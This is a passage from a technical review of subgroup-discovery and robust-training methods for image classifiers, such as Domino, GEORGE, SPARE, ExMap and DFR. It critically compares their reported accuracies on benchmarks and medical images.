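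The standard method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built on features from CLIP and similar networks trained to match images with text. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the features z, the true class y and the model's prediction ŷ together. The likelihood of one example is

Σⱼ P(slice j) · P(z | slice j) · [P(y | slice j) · P(ŷ | slice j)]^γ

where a "slice" is a cluster. A larger γ makes Domino group examples more by the type of error and less by appearance. GEORGE's mixture, by contrast, uses only the features.

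Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known failing subgroup, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs with rare or mislabelled subgroups, Domino's mixture was about twice as precise as GEORGE's clustering, although both used the same features. When the failure came from a misleading correlation, a simple baseline that sorted images by true and predicted class did better than Domino. Among the sources of features compared on X-rays, the classifier's own features, which GEORGE normally uses, did worst on rare and mislabelled subgroups but were competitive on misleading correlations.

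Konforti and colleagues repeated such a comparison on four image datasets with known failing subgroups. They matched each subgroup to the most similar cluster and measured two things: how many of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the subgroup, and how much of the whole cluster did. These are the results for ordinary networks, with the share of the top ten first:

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | k-means |
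|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% / 5% | 34% / 15% | 5% / 5% |
| CelebA (classifying sex) | 61% / 49% | 55% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75% / 58% | 64% / 26% | 12% / 13% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 44% / 14% | 33% / 23% | 5% / 5% |

A cluster's ten most typical images can overstate how much of the cluster belongs to a failing subgroup. On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten belonged to the failing subgroup, but only 5% of the full cluster did. Someone might identify the problem from the top images, but the cluster's accuracy would be a poor measure of how serious it was.

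On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues' own method reached 78% to 83% for the top ten and 70% to 76% for the full cluster. It clusters only misclassified images, using the predictions of a network trained to recognize named concepts such as parts of a bird. For Waterbirds these concepts include the background, so the network learned from labels for the attribute that defines the failing subgroups. GEORGE has no such labels, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

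### Evidence from medical imaging

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026), the researchers trained chest X-ray classifiers with deliberate flaws and ran Domino on them. For comparison, they measured how many of each classifier's errors belonged to the planted subgroup.

| Planted flaw | All errors | Domino's top ten, image features |
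|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung correlated with medical devices | 47% | 57% |
| Too few side views of enlarged hearts | 30% | 62% |
| Wrong labels on 30% of abnormal frontal views | 67% | 67% |

Clustering helped a lot with the rare subgroup, slightly with the correlation and not at all with the wrong labels. These gains may be overstated, because Liu and colleagues used the known answer to pick the best of up to five clusters. Adding the metadata raised the result for side views to 76%, but the metadata include the angle of each X-ray and so already identify the side views.

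Unlike planted flaws, the flaws a hospital needs to find are not known in advance. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to real chest X-rays and skin lesions. They fitted 15 clusters on validation images and measured accuracy in each cluster on separate test images. On the X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

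On the skin lesions they found a cluster with an accuracy of only 5%. It contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all its images must have been false alarms. This finding is less significant than it seems, because their version of Domino leaves out the true class but gives heavy weight to the prediction, so it tends to group lesions that the model calls malignant. Since malignancies are rare in this dataset, such a group will contain mostly false alarms whatever the lesions look like. The clusters did align well with visible features such as colour and size. In a separate test with artificial marks on X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues recovered the planted subgroups, but one cluster matched none of them, and nobody could say whether it was a real subgroup.

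In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) avoided this circularity by forming the clusters without using the errors. They studied two models that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They reduced the features of 4,010 videos with UMAP, clustered them with HDBSCAN, and combined many runs so that no cluster depended on one random start. After clustering, they tested whether the average error in each cluster was higher than in the rest of the data, accounting for patients with several videos. The two models shared two kinds of failure, on recordings made with a contrast agent and on poor-quality views of the heart. Both make medical sense, and finding them in two models trained at different hospitals is reassuring.

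Kabra and colleagues also used the features to predict the error on each new recording, so the system could withhold its estimate when the risk of error was high. A hospital can do this without retraining the model or naming the cluster.

### How often discovered subgroups are real

Finding a planted subgroup shows that a method can detect a real failure, but not how many of its other findings are false. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured this more directly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. In their study, 15 people with some training in machine learning looked at groups of photographs on which an object detector had failed. Each person described where they thought the model did badly, such as on photographs of broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy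 on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

Of the descriptions that could be checked, 73% were correct for the Domino method, 49% for the PlaneSpot method and 35% for random samples of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for both methods overall, so a group that looks coherent is no more likely to be a real failure. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a recognizable group and leave out the images that the model gets right. For 75% of the groups, at least one of three viewers gave a different description from the others.

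GEORGE is less exposed to this problem when it uses UMAP, because it doesn't select validation images by whether the model misclassified them. But the worst of several clusters can still have low accuracy by chance, especially if the clusters are small. A developer can check for this by finding the worst cluster on half of the validation data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a similar check for language models, called JANUS. It compares each suspected failure with the differences that appear when the group labels are shuffled, then tests those that pass on separate data. On a task with a planted difficulty, JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of them related to that difficulty. On samples from two public benchmarks it confirmed none, although another search method had reported groups with high error rates.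 When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, the test on separate data cut the share of audits with a false finding from 23.0% to 8.5% in the worst case.

However, such a check misses many real failures. With between 115 and 160 examples in total, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The rate reached 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points. An audit of that size can confirm a failure as large as the one on Waterbirds, but would usually miss a smaller one that still matters to patients.

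## Reported gains in worst-subclass accuracy

GEORGE's second network is meant to improve accuracy on the failing subclasses that clustering finds. The main evidence that this works comes from Sohoni and colleagues, who compared GEORGE on all four datasets with ordinary training (ERM) and with oracle group DRO, which uses the true subclass labels. The table gives their revised results from 2022, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that GEORGE closed. For Waterbirds, this is (76.2 − 63.3)/(90.7 − 63.3), or 47%.

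| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Oracle group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst subclass | 63.3 ± 1.6% | 76.2 ± 2.0% | 90.7 ± 0.4% | 47% |
| U-MNIST, worst subclass | 93.9 ± 0.6% | 95.7 ± 0.6% | 96.8 ± 0.4% | 62% |
| CelebA, worst subclass | 40.3 ± 2.3% | 53.7 ± 1.3% | 89.3 ± 0.9% | 27% |
| ISIC, benign without patch (AUC) | 0.922 ± 0.003 | 0.912 ± 0.005 | 0.923 ± 0.003 | – |
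| ISIC, benign with biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 ± 0.005 | 0.876 ± 0.006 | 0.875 ± 0.004 | – |

GEORGE raises worst-subclass accuracy by similar amounts on Waterbirds and CelebA, 12.9 and 13.4 points, but accuracy remains much lower on CelebA. GEORGE still misclassifies 46% of blond men there, compared with 11% for the oracle. It closes the largest share of the gap to the oracle on U-MNIST because that gap is only 2.9 points. That share is also uncertain, since the intervals are consistent with a gain of about 1.0 to 2.6 points, or between a third and nine tenths of the gap.

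The figures are averages over ten training runs, or five on CelebA. Each interval is plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of runs. For five runs, the correct multiplier is 2.78, from the t-distribution, so the CelebA intervals should be about 40% wider. GEORGE still beats ERM on CelebA with the wider intervals.

The intervals also omit the uncertainty from which images were sampled for the test set. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, which adds a standard error of about 3.7 points at GEORGE's accuracy. GEORGE classifies 24 more of these men correctly than ERM does. On U-MNIST, it correctly classifies about 18 more of the 974 test images of the digit 8.

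A conference reviewer of the paper by Sohoni and colleagues wanted other metrics to show what improves and what worsens. One such metric, the unweighted mean of the subclass accuracies, rose on Waterbirds from 83.8% with ERM to 86.7% with GEORGE. The mean of the three subclasses other than the worst went from 90.6% to 90.2%, so the gain came from the worst subclass. On U-MNIST, the unweighted mean over all subclasses fell slightly, from 98.2% to 97.9%.

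### The cost in overall accuracy

Group DRO gives up some average performance to improve the worst group. These are the overall results for the same models:

| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Oracle group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 95.7% | 92.7% |
| U-MNIST | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
| ISIC (AUC) | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.933 |

GEORGE loses 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, in both cases less than the oracle loses. On U-MNIST it loses 0.6 points, or 0.1 with the 98.2% that Sohoni and colleagues report for ERM elsewhere in the paper as the baseline.

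GEORGE's 13-point gain over ERM applies to a very small group, whereas its loss of about one point applies to the whole test set. On CelebA's 19,962 test images, GEORGE classifies 24 more blond men correctly than ERM but about 220 fewer images correctly overall. The oracle classifies 88 more blond men correctly than ERM but about 580 fewer images overall. Whether either tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to fail one group consistently than to spread a larger number of errors over everyone.

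### Group DRO with uninformative groups

Besides using clusters, GEORGE differs from ERM in its objective and, on Waterbirds and CelebA, in its much stronger regularization. To separate these effects, Sohoni and colleagues ran group DRO with two kinds of groups that contain no information about the subclasses. The first control used the classes themselves as groups. The second split each class at random into groups of the same sizes as the true subclasses.

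Sohoni and colleagues show the results in a chart without printing the numbers. They report that GEORGE did worse than the controls only on CelebA. Both controls therefore improved on ERM by more than GEORGE's 13.4 points there, without using any information about which blond people were men, so GEORGE's gain over ERM on CelebA cannot be credited to its clusters. In a footnote to the 2020 conference proceedings version, they write that GEORGE outperforms such baselines, but they had already reported the CelebA exception in that version's appendix.

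Weighting the classes alone could help on CelebA. Blond people make up 15% of the training images, and ERM fails on blond men by labeling them "not blond". If group DRO puts half its weight on the blond class, blond men's share of the weight rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. More importantly, the decision boundary shifts towards labeling more people blond. Strong regularization is unlikely to be the explanation, since ERM with strong weight decay reached only 37.8% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

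The random groups should behave in much the same way. A random sample of the blond class has about the same average loss as the whole class, so group DRO will mostly balance the two classes. In the proceedings, Sohoni and colleagues argue that random clusters should do no harm because training on them would resemble ERM. That argument holds if the classes have similar losses, but not on CelebA, where one class is much smaller and harder than the other.

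It is less clear why GEORGE did worse than the controls. Its CelebA clusters come from the loss component, so one cluster in the "not blond" class presumably holds the people the first network came closest to classifying as blond. Group DRO would give that cluster a high weight too, which would move the decision boundary back in the direction that misclassifies more blond men. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

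Waterbirds is a better test of the clusters because it has a rare subclass in each class: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Moving the boundary to improve accuracy on waterbirds on land makes the network classify more birds as waterbirds, which lowers accuracy on landbirds on water, so balancing the classes can't fix both. GEORGE found a cluster rich in each rare subclass, and training a network to do well on both clusters encourages it to use the bird instead of the background.

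Good clusters can also make a large difference on CelebA, as the 87.3% with BiT features showed.

### No gain on the skin lesions

On ISIC, GEORGE did not improve the AUC for either definition of the subclasses. For benign lesions without a patch, the AUC fell by 0.010, slightly more than the variation between runs would explain. But the test set has 2,392 images, of which roughly 230 should be malignant, so a difference this small doesn't mean much.

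The overall AUC fell by more, from 0.957 to 0.927. The AUC over all benign images is the average of the subclass AUCs weighted by size, so we can work out where the loss occurred. If half of the benign images have a patch, ERM's AUC on that half must be 2 × 0.957 − 0.922, or 0.992. The same calculation gives 0.942 for GEORGE and 0.943 for the oracle. Both robust networks therefore did worse than ERM on the easy images, which have patches, and no better on the harder ones without them. The loss might not matter in a clinic, where patients don't wear these patches, but the extra training wouldn't help there either.

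On ISIC, GEORGE's clusters separated the images with and without patches almost perfectly. The oracle used the true patch labels and still did not improve on ERM, which suggests that better clusters would not have helped. This result would be expected if inherent hardness limits accuracy on ISIC.

The argument is a little less direct for the lesions that needed a biopsy, because the oracle trained on patch labels and had no biopsy labels. However, GEORGE found a cluster of these lesions in most runs, and training on it did not help.

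Later results are similar. Garg and colleagues report AUCs for nine methods on ISIC, including ERM and the oracle. On biopsied lesions, the best method has an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.875 for ERM. On benign lesions without a patch, the best has 0.924, compared with 0.922 for ERM. Just Train Twice did much worse than ERM, at 0.827 and 0.862 respectively. This could happen if many of the misclassified images it upweights can't be classified correctly however much weight they get.

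GEORGE and the method of Garg and colleagues both use a ResNet-50 on ISIC, so these results don't rule out a gain from a larger network.

### Changes between the 2020 and 2022 versions

The headline gain reported for GEORGE (Sohoni et al.) varies by source. The proceedings abstract gives "up to 14 percentage points", the abstract in an online record of the same paper gives 15, and the 2022 revision gives 22. The largest gain in the proceedings results is 12.9 points, on Waterbirds, which matches neither of the two earlier figures.

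The reported gain rose by seven points to 22 because the later version selected and compared the Waterbirds models on evenly split validation data, not because the method improved. Sohoni and colleagues had mentioned this case in a footnote in 2020, where GEORGE's accuracy rose to 82.6% and the other methods' accuracy hardly changed. With the same reweighting, the two versions report identical worst-subclass accuracies on Waterbirds.

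Other results did change:

| Result | Proceedings, 2020 | Revision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA worst subclass: ERM / GEORGE / oracle | 41.1% / 52.4% / 85.9% | 40.3% / 53.7% / 89.3% |
| ISIC biopsy AUC: ERM / GEORGE / oracle | 0.872 / 0.881 / 0.876 | 0.875 / 0.876 / 0.875 |
| Cluster of 8s: precision / recall | 0.81 / 0.80 in all runs | 0.54 / 0.74 in 80% of runs |

The change on ISIC matters most. In the proceedings, Sohoni and colleagues counted the rise from 0.872 to 0.881 as an improvement on a clinically meaningful subclass. The intervals were ±0.010 and ±0.005, so the 0.009 difference was within the noise. In the revision, it shrank to 0.001. Someone who cites only the proceedings could still report GEORGE as a success on medical images.

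The clusters of 8s look considerably worse in the revision, although GEORGE's accuracy on U-MNIST is 95.7% in both versions. The BiT clusters look better in the revision. In the 2020 version, their precision on blond men was 0.15, barely above the 0.13 of the standard clusters, yet worst-subclass accuracy was 86.0% with the BiT clusters and 52.4% with the standard ones. The revision puts the BiT clusters' precision at about 0.93, which makes that gain much easier to understand.

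The proceedings also report that, across all four datasets, GEORGE cut the average error on the worst subclass by over 23%, and the oracle cut it by 50%. These averages obscure differences between the datasets. The clusters plausibly helped on two of them, simpler groups worked better on another, and nothing worked on the fourth.

### GEORGE beside later methods

In June 2026, Garg and colleagues published a table that compares GEORGE with several newer methods. Their own method, neural classification trees, repeatedly divides each class into examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong, and gives each part its own output. ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features of an ordinary network and retrains only the last layer on validation data with equal numbers from each group. *Correct-N-Contrast*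 (2022) introduced CnC, which uses a first network's predictions to choose examples for contrastive training.

The figures are worst-subclass accuracies, and an asterisk marks those that Garg and colleagues copied from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3%* | 40.3%* | 93.9%* | 0.0%* |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2%* | 53.7%* | 95.7%* | 76.4%* |
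| ExMap | None | 92.5%* | 84.4%* | 96.7% | – |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 72.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7%* | 81.1%* | 92.2% | 74.5%* |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5%* | 88.8%* | 92.8% | 77.4%* |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1%* | 86.9%* | 97.1% | – |
| Oracle group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7%* | 89.3%* | 96.8%* | 78.5%* |

Several methods now do much better than GEORGE on Waterbirds and CelebA. Just Train Twice, CnC and DFR benefit from true group labels on the validation data, but ExMap and the classification trees beat GEORGE without them, by at least 11 points on Waterbirds and 30 on CelebA.

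Part of the Waterbirds difference comes from how the developers chose their models. GEORGE's 76.2% was measured with validation data reweighted to resemble the training set. Garg and colleagues describe their validation set as balanced across the groups and mention no such reweighting. Without the reweighting, GEORGE's accuracy was 83.3%, which would reduce the classification trees' lead from 11.8 points to 4.7.

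No such adjustment can explain the difference on CelebA, which is over 30 points, because selecting GEORGE's model with true subclass labels added only about one point. But the newer methods lose more average accuracy. The classification trees average 88.4% on CelebA and ExMap 91.8%, compared with GEORGE's 94.6%. If the 88.4% refers to the ordinary test set, the trees correctly classify about 82 more blond men than ERM does, but nearly 1,500 fewer images overall.

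The order is quite different on U-MNIST, where GEORGE is ahead of Just Train Twice, CnC and the classification trees, all of which do slightly worse than ERM. Unlike GEORGE's UMAP clusters, these three methods depend on the first network's mistakes or predictions, which carry little information about the 8s. *BARACK* (2022), which presents a method for data where only some examples have group labels, also found that CnC fell below ERM on U-MNIST and on U-CIFAR10, a similar dataset of small photographs, even after tuning.

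In Garg and colleagues' table, their trees beat GEORGE on Waterbirds, CelebA and ISIC but not on U-MNIST or coloured MNIST. The trees' U-MNIST result also varied a lot, at 93.7 ± 2.5%. Garg and colleagues nevertheless write that the trees improve on ERM and GEORGE on almost every benchmark.

ExMap and DFR both exceed the oracle on Waterbirds, and DFR also does so on U-MNIST. The oracle is Group DRO trained with true subclass labels, which is only one way of using those labels, and its result depends on regularization and tuning. The 47% of the gap that GEORGE closed on Waterbirds is therefore the gap to one good method rather than to an upper limit.

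The trees also train faster than GEORGE. Garg and colleagues report that, on a single H100 processor, GEORGE took 113 minutes on Waterbirds and their method took 28. On CelebA the times were 337 and 42 minutes. On ISIC the difference was small, at 130 and 106 minutes.

### Coloured MNIST

GEORGE's largest gain is on coloured MNIST, which was not among its original four datasets. The task is to sort handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each. In the training set, 99.5% of the images in a class have that class's own colour, and the rest have one of the other four colours. This gives 25 combinations of class and colour, and the 20 mismatched ones have about 13 training images each. In the test set, colour is unrelated to class.

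ERM's average accuracy on this test is 20.1%, which is what a network would get by looking only at colour, since one image in five has the matching colour. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%. GEORGE raises the average to 89.5% and the worst-group accuracy to 76.4 ± 2.3%, which is barely distinguishable from the oracle's 78.5 ± 4.5%. GEORGE closes about 97% of the worst-group gap between ERM and the oracle without any colour labels.

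This result is striking for such rare groups, and it partly answers a question raised in the conference review about the original experiments, all of which had only two classes. But coloured MNIST probably suits GEORGE unusually well. If the first network classifies images with matching colours correctly and those with mismatched colours wrongly, its decision boundary already separates the two groups. The validation set also has no correlation between colour and class, so it contains plenty of mismatched images for GEORGE to use when selecting its final model. Waterbirds has a weaker correlation and much more complicated images, and GEORGE closed only half of the gap there.

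### Reruns and copied results

Garg and colleagues took the GEORGE figures in the 2026 table from earlier papers, using Sohoni and colleagues for the four original datasets and *Correct-N-Contrast* for coloured MNIST. They say they did not retrain GEORGE, but they list its running time on their own hardware, and it is unclear how they obtained it. They tuned their own method with 50 to 100 trials per dataset. GEORGE got no comparable search, and its settings for Waterbirds and CelebA date from 2019.

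*Correct-N-Contrast* ran GEORGE on coloured MNIST, using the original code. This was a new test by some of the same people, since Sohoni and Christopher Ré worked on both papers. For its other comparisons, it copied the published GEORGE results. *BARACK* reran the other methods in its main comparison but copied GEORGE's results on U-MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Because several papers repeat the same few numbers, their agreement adds no evidence.

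Copying another method's published results can matter, because such results have changed when others reran the experiments. *BARACK* averaged five runs of Just Train Twice and got a somewhat better result on Waterbirds and a worse one on CelebA than the original paper, which reported a single run. Garg and colleagues use the original figures for both datasets.

The best independent check on GEORGE comes from Zeng and colleagues, who reran it on Waterbirds for their tests of GraSP and reproduced the improvement. Their accuracies for ERM, GEORGE and the oracle are all a little lower than in the original paper, but GEORGE's gain of 14.4 points over ERM is slightly larger and closes 56% of the gap between ERM and the oracle.

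## Variants that cluster other signals or use the clusters differently

GEORGE clusters the features of a fully trained network and then runs group DRO on the clusters. Later methods change when the clustering happens, which signal it uses, how training uses the groups, or whether the groups come from a separate network. Most change several of these at once, so a higher accuracy doesn't show which change helped. Ablations that vary one step and hold the others fixed are more informative.

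### Clustering after one or two epochs

A network that has memorized its few waterbirds on land may give them much the same output as other waterbirds. SPARE therefore clusters before the network has had time to memorize them. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, base the method on an analysis of a two-layer network. (This is a different team from the one that recovered ten classes from five labels.) Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. If the classes have labels +1 and −1, a misleading feature s of strength ‖v_s‖ contributes to the output after t steps an amount roughly proportional to

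t ‖v_s‖² (n₊ₛ − n₋ₛ)/n

where n₊ₛ and n₋ₛ are the numbers of training examples in each class that have the feature, and n is the total number of examples.

In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds are on water, so the last factor is 873/4,795, or 0.18. For land it is (56 − 3,498)/4,795, or −0.72. The background therefore pushes the output up for waterbirds on water and down for waterbirds on land, and the gap grows with every step. However, the theorem requires more training examples than input dimensions, and Waterbirds has only 4,795 examples, while a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 dimensions. The theorem also assumes random initial weights, but the Waterbirds experiments start from a pretrained ResNet-50. The theory is a reason to try early clustering on such data but doesn't guarantee it will work.

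On the benchmarks, SPARE trains for one or two epochs, clusters the network's class scores within each class by k-means, and chooses k by silhouette score. In a two-class task, this is close to clustering GEORGE's loss component much earlier in training. SPARE then trains with the ordinary loss but, within each class, samples each example with probability proportional to (1/m)^λ, where m is the size of its cluster. With λ = 1, every cluster appears equally often. With λ = 2, a cluster of 100 examples appears ten times as often as a cluster of 1,000, and with λ = 3 a hundred times as often. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1 when the silhouette score is at least 0.9 and to 2 or 3 when it is lower.

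SPARE's worst-subclass accuracy is 91.6% on Waterbirds, 90.3% on CelebA and 83.0% on coloured MNIST. The paper's figures for oracle group DRO are lower, at 89.9%, 88.9% and 78.5%. On Waterbirds, SPARE took 76 minutes and ERM took 72.

Their main ablation keeps SPARE's Waterbirds clusters and changes only the second stage. Group DRO on these clusters reaches 87.6%, and upsampling as in Just Train Twice reaches 86.2%, so SPARE's sampling adds at least four points. They also compare the 87.6% with GEORGE's published 76.2% and credit the 11.4-point difference to better groups. But they note that group DRO needs tuning on validation data with subclass labels, and the GEORGE model that scored 76.2% was selected without those labels. When Sohoni and colleagues selected GEORGE's model by true worst-subclass accuracy, it reached 83.8%, which leaves a difference of about four points. Even this smaller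 difference does not isolate the effect of clustering early, because SPARE also uses a different signal and clustering algorithm.

SPARE's benchmark results depend on subclass labels too. Yang and colleagues chose the clustering epoch by how well the clusters captured the labelled subclasses in the validation data. On CelebA they clustered penultimate-layer features instead of class scores, because this gave better worst-subclass accuracy.

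They also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes and no subclass labels. They inspected the clusters from a few early epochs and found that one group of insects was mostly on green leaves. They then labelled the backgrounds of insects and frogs by hand and measured accuracy on the unusual combinations. The lowest accuracy was 92.3% for SPARE and 80.8% for both ERM and GEORGE. The frog accuracies are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the rare frog group had 26 test images and that the difference was three images. The comparison also favours SPARE because its clusters revealed the pattern used to define the test groups.

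UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images, has two misleading cues, the background and an object beside the car. SPARE's worst-group accuracy is 76.9% in the paper's main results, but 87.7% when calculated from its separate figures for the drop in accuracy on unusual combinations. Both are far above the accuracies reported for GEORGE (35.2%) and Just Train Twice (55.8%).

### Clustering heatmaps

A feature vector can contain information that has little effect on the prediction. A heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to it, so clustering heatmaps should group images by the evidence the network used. The methods below compute heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts from the score of a class and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

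Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₗ zₗⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contribute 4, 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of 4, 3 and −1. Repeating this back to the image gives every pixel a relevance, and these add up to the original score.

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, looks for clusters among these heatmaps, typically within one class. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method links each heatmap hᵢ to its nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

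sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

SpRAy then computes the matrix I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the graph's weights and D has the sum of each row of S on its diagonal. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give the heatmaps new coordinates, which k-means or DBSCAN clusters. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, so a wide gap after the k-th smallest eigenvalue suggests k clusters. A person then inspects and labels the clusters. In one example, half of the images of the digit 0 are red and all other digits are white. SpRAy finds two clusters of 0s, one that the network recognizes by colour and one that it recognizes by shape.

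SpRAy can also cluster the relevance of neurons in a deeper layer instead of that of pixels. This helps when two cues cover the same part of the image, such as a tissue sample's colour cast and its structure.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy as a source of group labels on five image datasets. They trained a biased network on each, then corrected it with several methods, including group DRO and retraining the last layer. They ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true groups and once with SpRAy's. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex cues and severe imbalance. A person's sex, for example, affects the hair, chin, eyebrows and makeup, so the heatmaps for that cue are harder to cluster than those for a simple cue such as a watermark.

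The imbalance in most of these tests was extreme, with only eight training images in the smallest group. A graph linking each heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours would have to connect each of those eight images' heatmaps to at least three from other groups. The test also differs from GEORGE's procedure because it applied group DRO to an already biased network instead of training a second one from the start.

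*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) removes the manual step. It computes heatmaps for the validation images, shrinks them, and applies spectral clustering, choosing the number of clusters by the largest gap among the ten smallest eigenvalues. It clusters all classes together, then splits each cluster by class. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this worked better than clustering each class separately, but give no figures. This is possibly because a cue shared by both classes forms a larger cluster when the classes are together. For example, the Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, but 600 birds on land in total. The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference on Waterbirds, where k-means gave 92.5% and spectral clustering 92.6%.

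### Retraining only the last layer

ExMap's main results use deep feature reweighting (DFR) rather than group DRO. DFR retrains only the last layer, here with ExMap's clusters in place of the true subclass labels. The procedure randomly subsamples every group to the size of the smallest, fits a logistic regression on the remaining images, and averages the weights over 20 such subsamples. It chooses the regularization strength by accuracy on the worst cluster, so this step needs no subclass labels either.

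Chakraborty and colleagues also applied DFR to clusters of features, which they call GEORGE (DFR). Comparing it with ExMap shows the effect of the heatmaps, and comparing it with the original GEORGE shows the effect of the other changes.

| Clusters | Second stage | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Group DRO (published GEORGE result) | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Features | DFR | 91.7% | 83.3% |
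| Heatmaps | DFR | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| True subclasses | DFR | 92.1% | 86.9% |

Heatmaps account for only 0.8 points of ExMap's lead over GEORGE on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. The other 15.5 and 29.6 points come from the rest of the procedure. On Waterbirds, much of that remainder may be due to the evenly split validation images. CelebA's validation set is as unbalanced as its training set, so it offers no such advantage. Giving the two classes equal weight probably explains part of the gain on CelebA, since simple controls that mainly balanced the classes had already beaten GEORGE there.

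Clustering heatmaps instead of features helped more in two other tests. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, average accuracy was 78.5% with heatmap clusters, 73.2% with feature clusters and 44.2% with ERM. On UrbanCars, when both the background and the nearby object were unusual, accuracy fell by 30.7 points with heatmap clusters, 63.4 with feature clusters and 69.0 with ERM. The evidence for heatmaps is therefore stronger for images with several misleading cues than for the standard benchmarks.

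### Weighting clusters by size and loss

Instead of using group DRO, the pseudo-attribute method of Seo and colleagues weights each example by its cluster's average loss divided by the cluster's size. In their tests on CelebA's hair colour task, worst-subclass accuracy was 41.0% with neither factor, 57.4% with loss alone, 76.6% with size alone and 82.5% with both. They regard the version with loss alone as closely related to GEORGE, although that version minimizes a weighted average loss rather than the worst cluster's loss.

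Dividing by size does more than protect small clusters. If both classes have the same number of clusters, it also gives them equal total weight, which raises the blond class from 15% to 50%. To see how much of the gain class balance could explain, one can compare the method with plain class weighting, which uses no clusters. In an appendix, Seo and colleagues report both for 26 CelebA attributes whose labels are correlated with sex, along with their own runs of GEORGE:

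| Method | Worst-subclass accuracy, average over 26 tasks |
|---|---|
| ERM | 36.8% |
| GEORGE | 50.4% |
| Class weighting | 58.0% |
| Pseudo-attribute weighting | 67.8% |
| Oracle group DRO | 68.0% |

Class weighting beat GEORGE on 17 of the 26 tasks. This agrees with the controls that Sohoni and colleagues ran on hair colour, and shows the same problem for many other attributes of the same faces. GEORGE was also unstable on hair colour, averaging 65.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

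Pseudo-attribute weighting beat class weighting on all 26 tasks, so class balance alone can't account for its results. The ten-point gain over class weighting could come from the clusters' sizes, their losses or both. On Waterbirds, where each class has its own rare subclass, the method raised worst-subclass accuracy from 62.4% to 71.4%, about halfway to oracle group DRO's 80.8%.

### Taking the groups from the network in training

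All the methods so far fix their groups before the final training begins. In *ProME* (August 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues argue against taking these groups from a separate, frozen network. They argue that such groups reflect what was hard for that network, which may no longer match the second network's features as it learns. They call this an environment–representation mismatch, where an "environment" is one of the groups.

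The neural classification trees of Garg and colleagues don't need a separate first network. A single network splits each group according to the network's errors, then continues training on the new groups. The tree's depth T replaces the number of clusters k, since each class has up to 2^(T−1) groups. Each new level must keep worst-group accuracy, measured on validation data without subclass labels, within a statistical tolerance of the best so far. If the best is 90% on a group of 200 images, the tolerance is about 4 points. The "hard" groups captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of benign skin lesions without a patch.

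ProME uses only two groups and does not cluster within classes. It first trains a network for a few epochs (five on photographs and text), scales every feature vector φ(x) to length 1, and computes a prototype μ for each class, which is the average of the class's feature vectors, also scaled to length 1. The margin of an example with label y is

s = cos(φ(x), μ_y) − cos(φ(x), μ_other)

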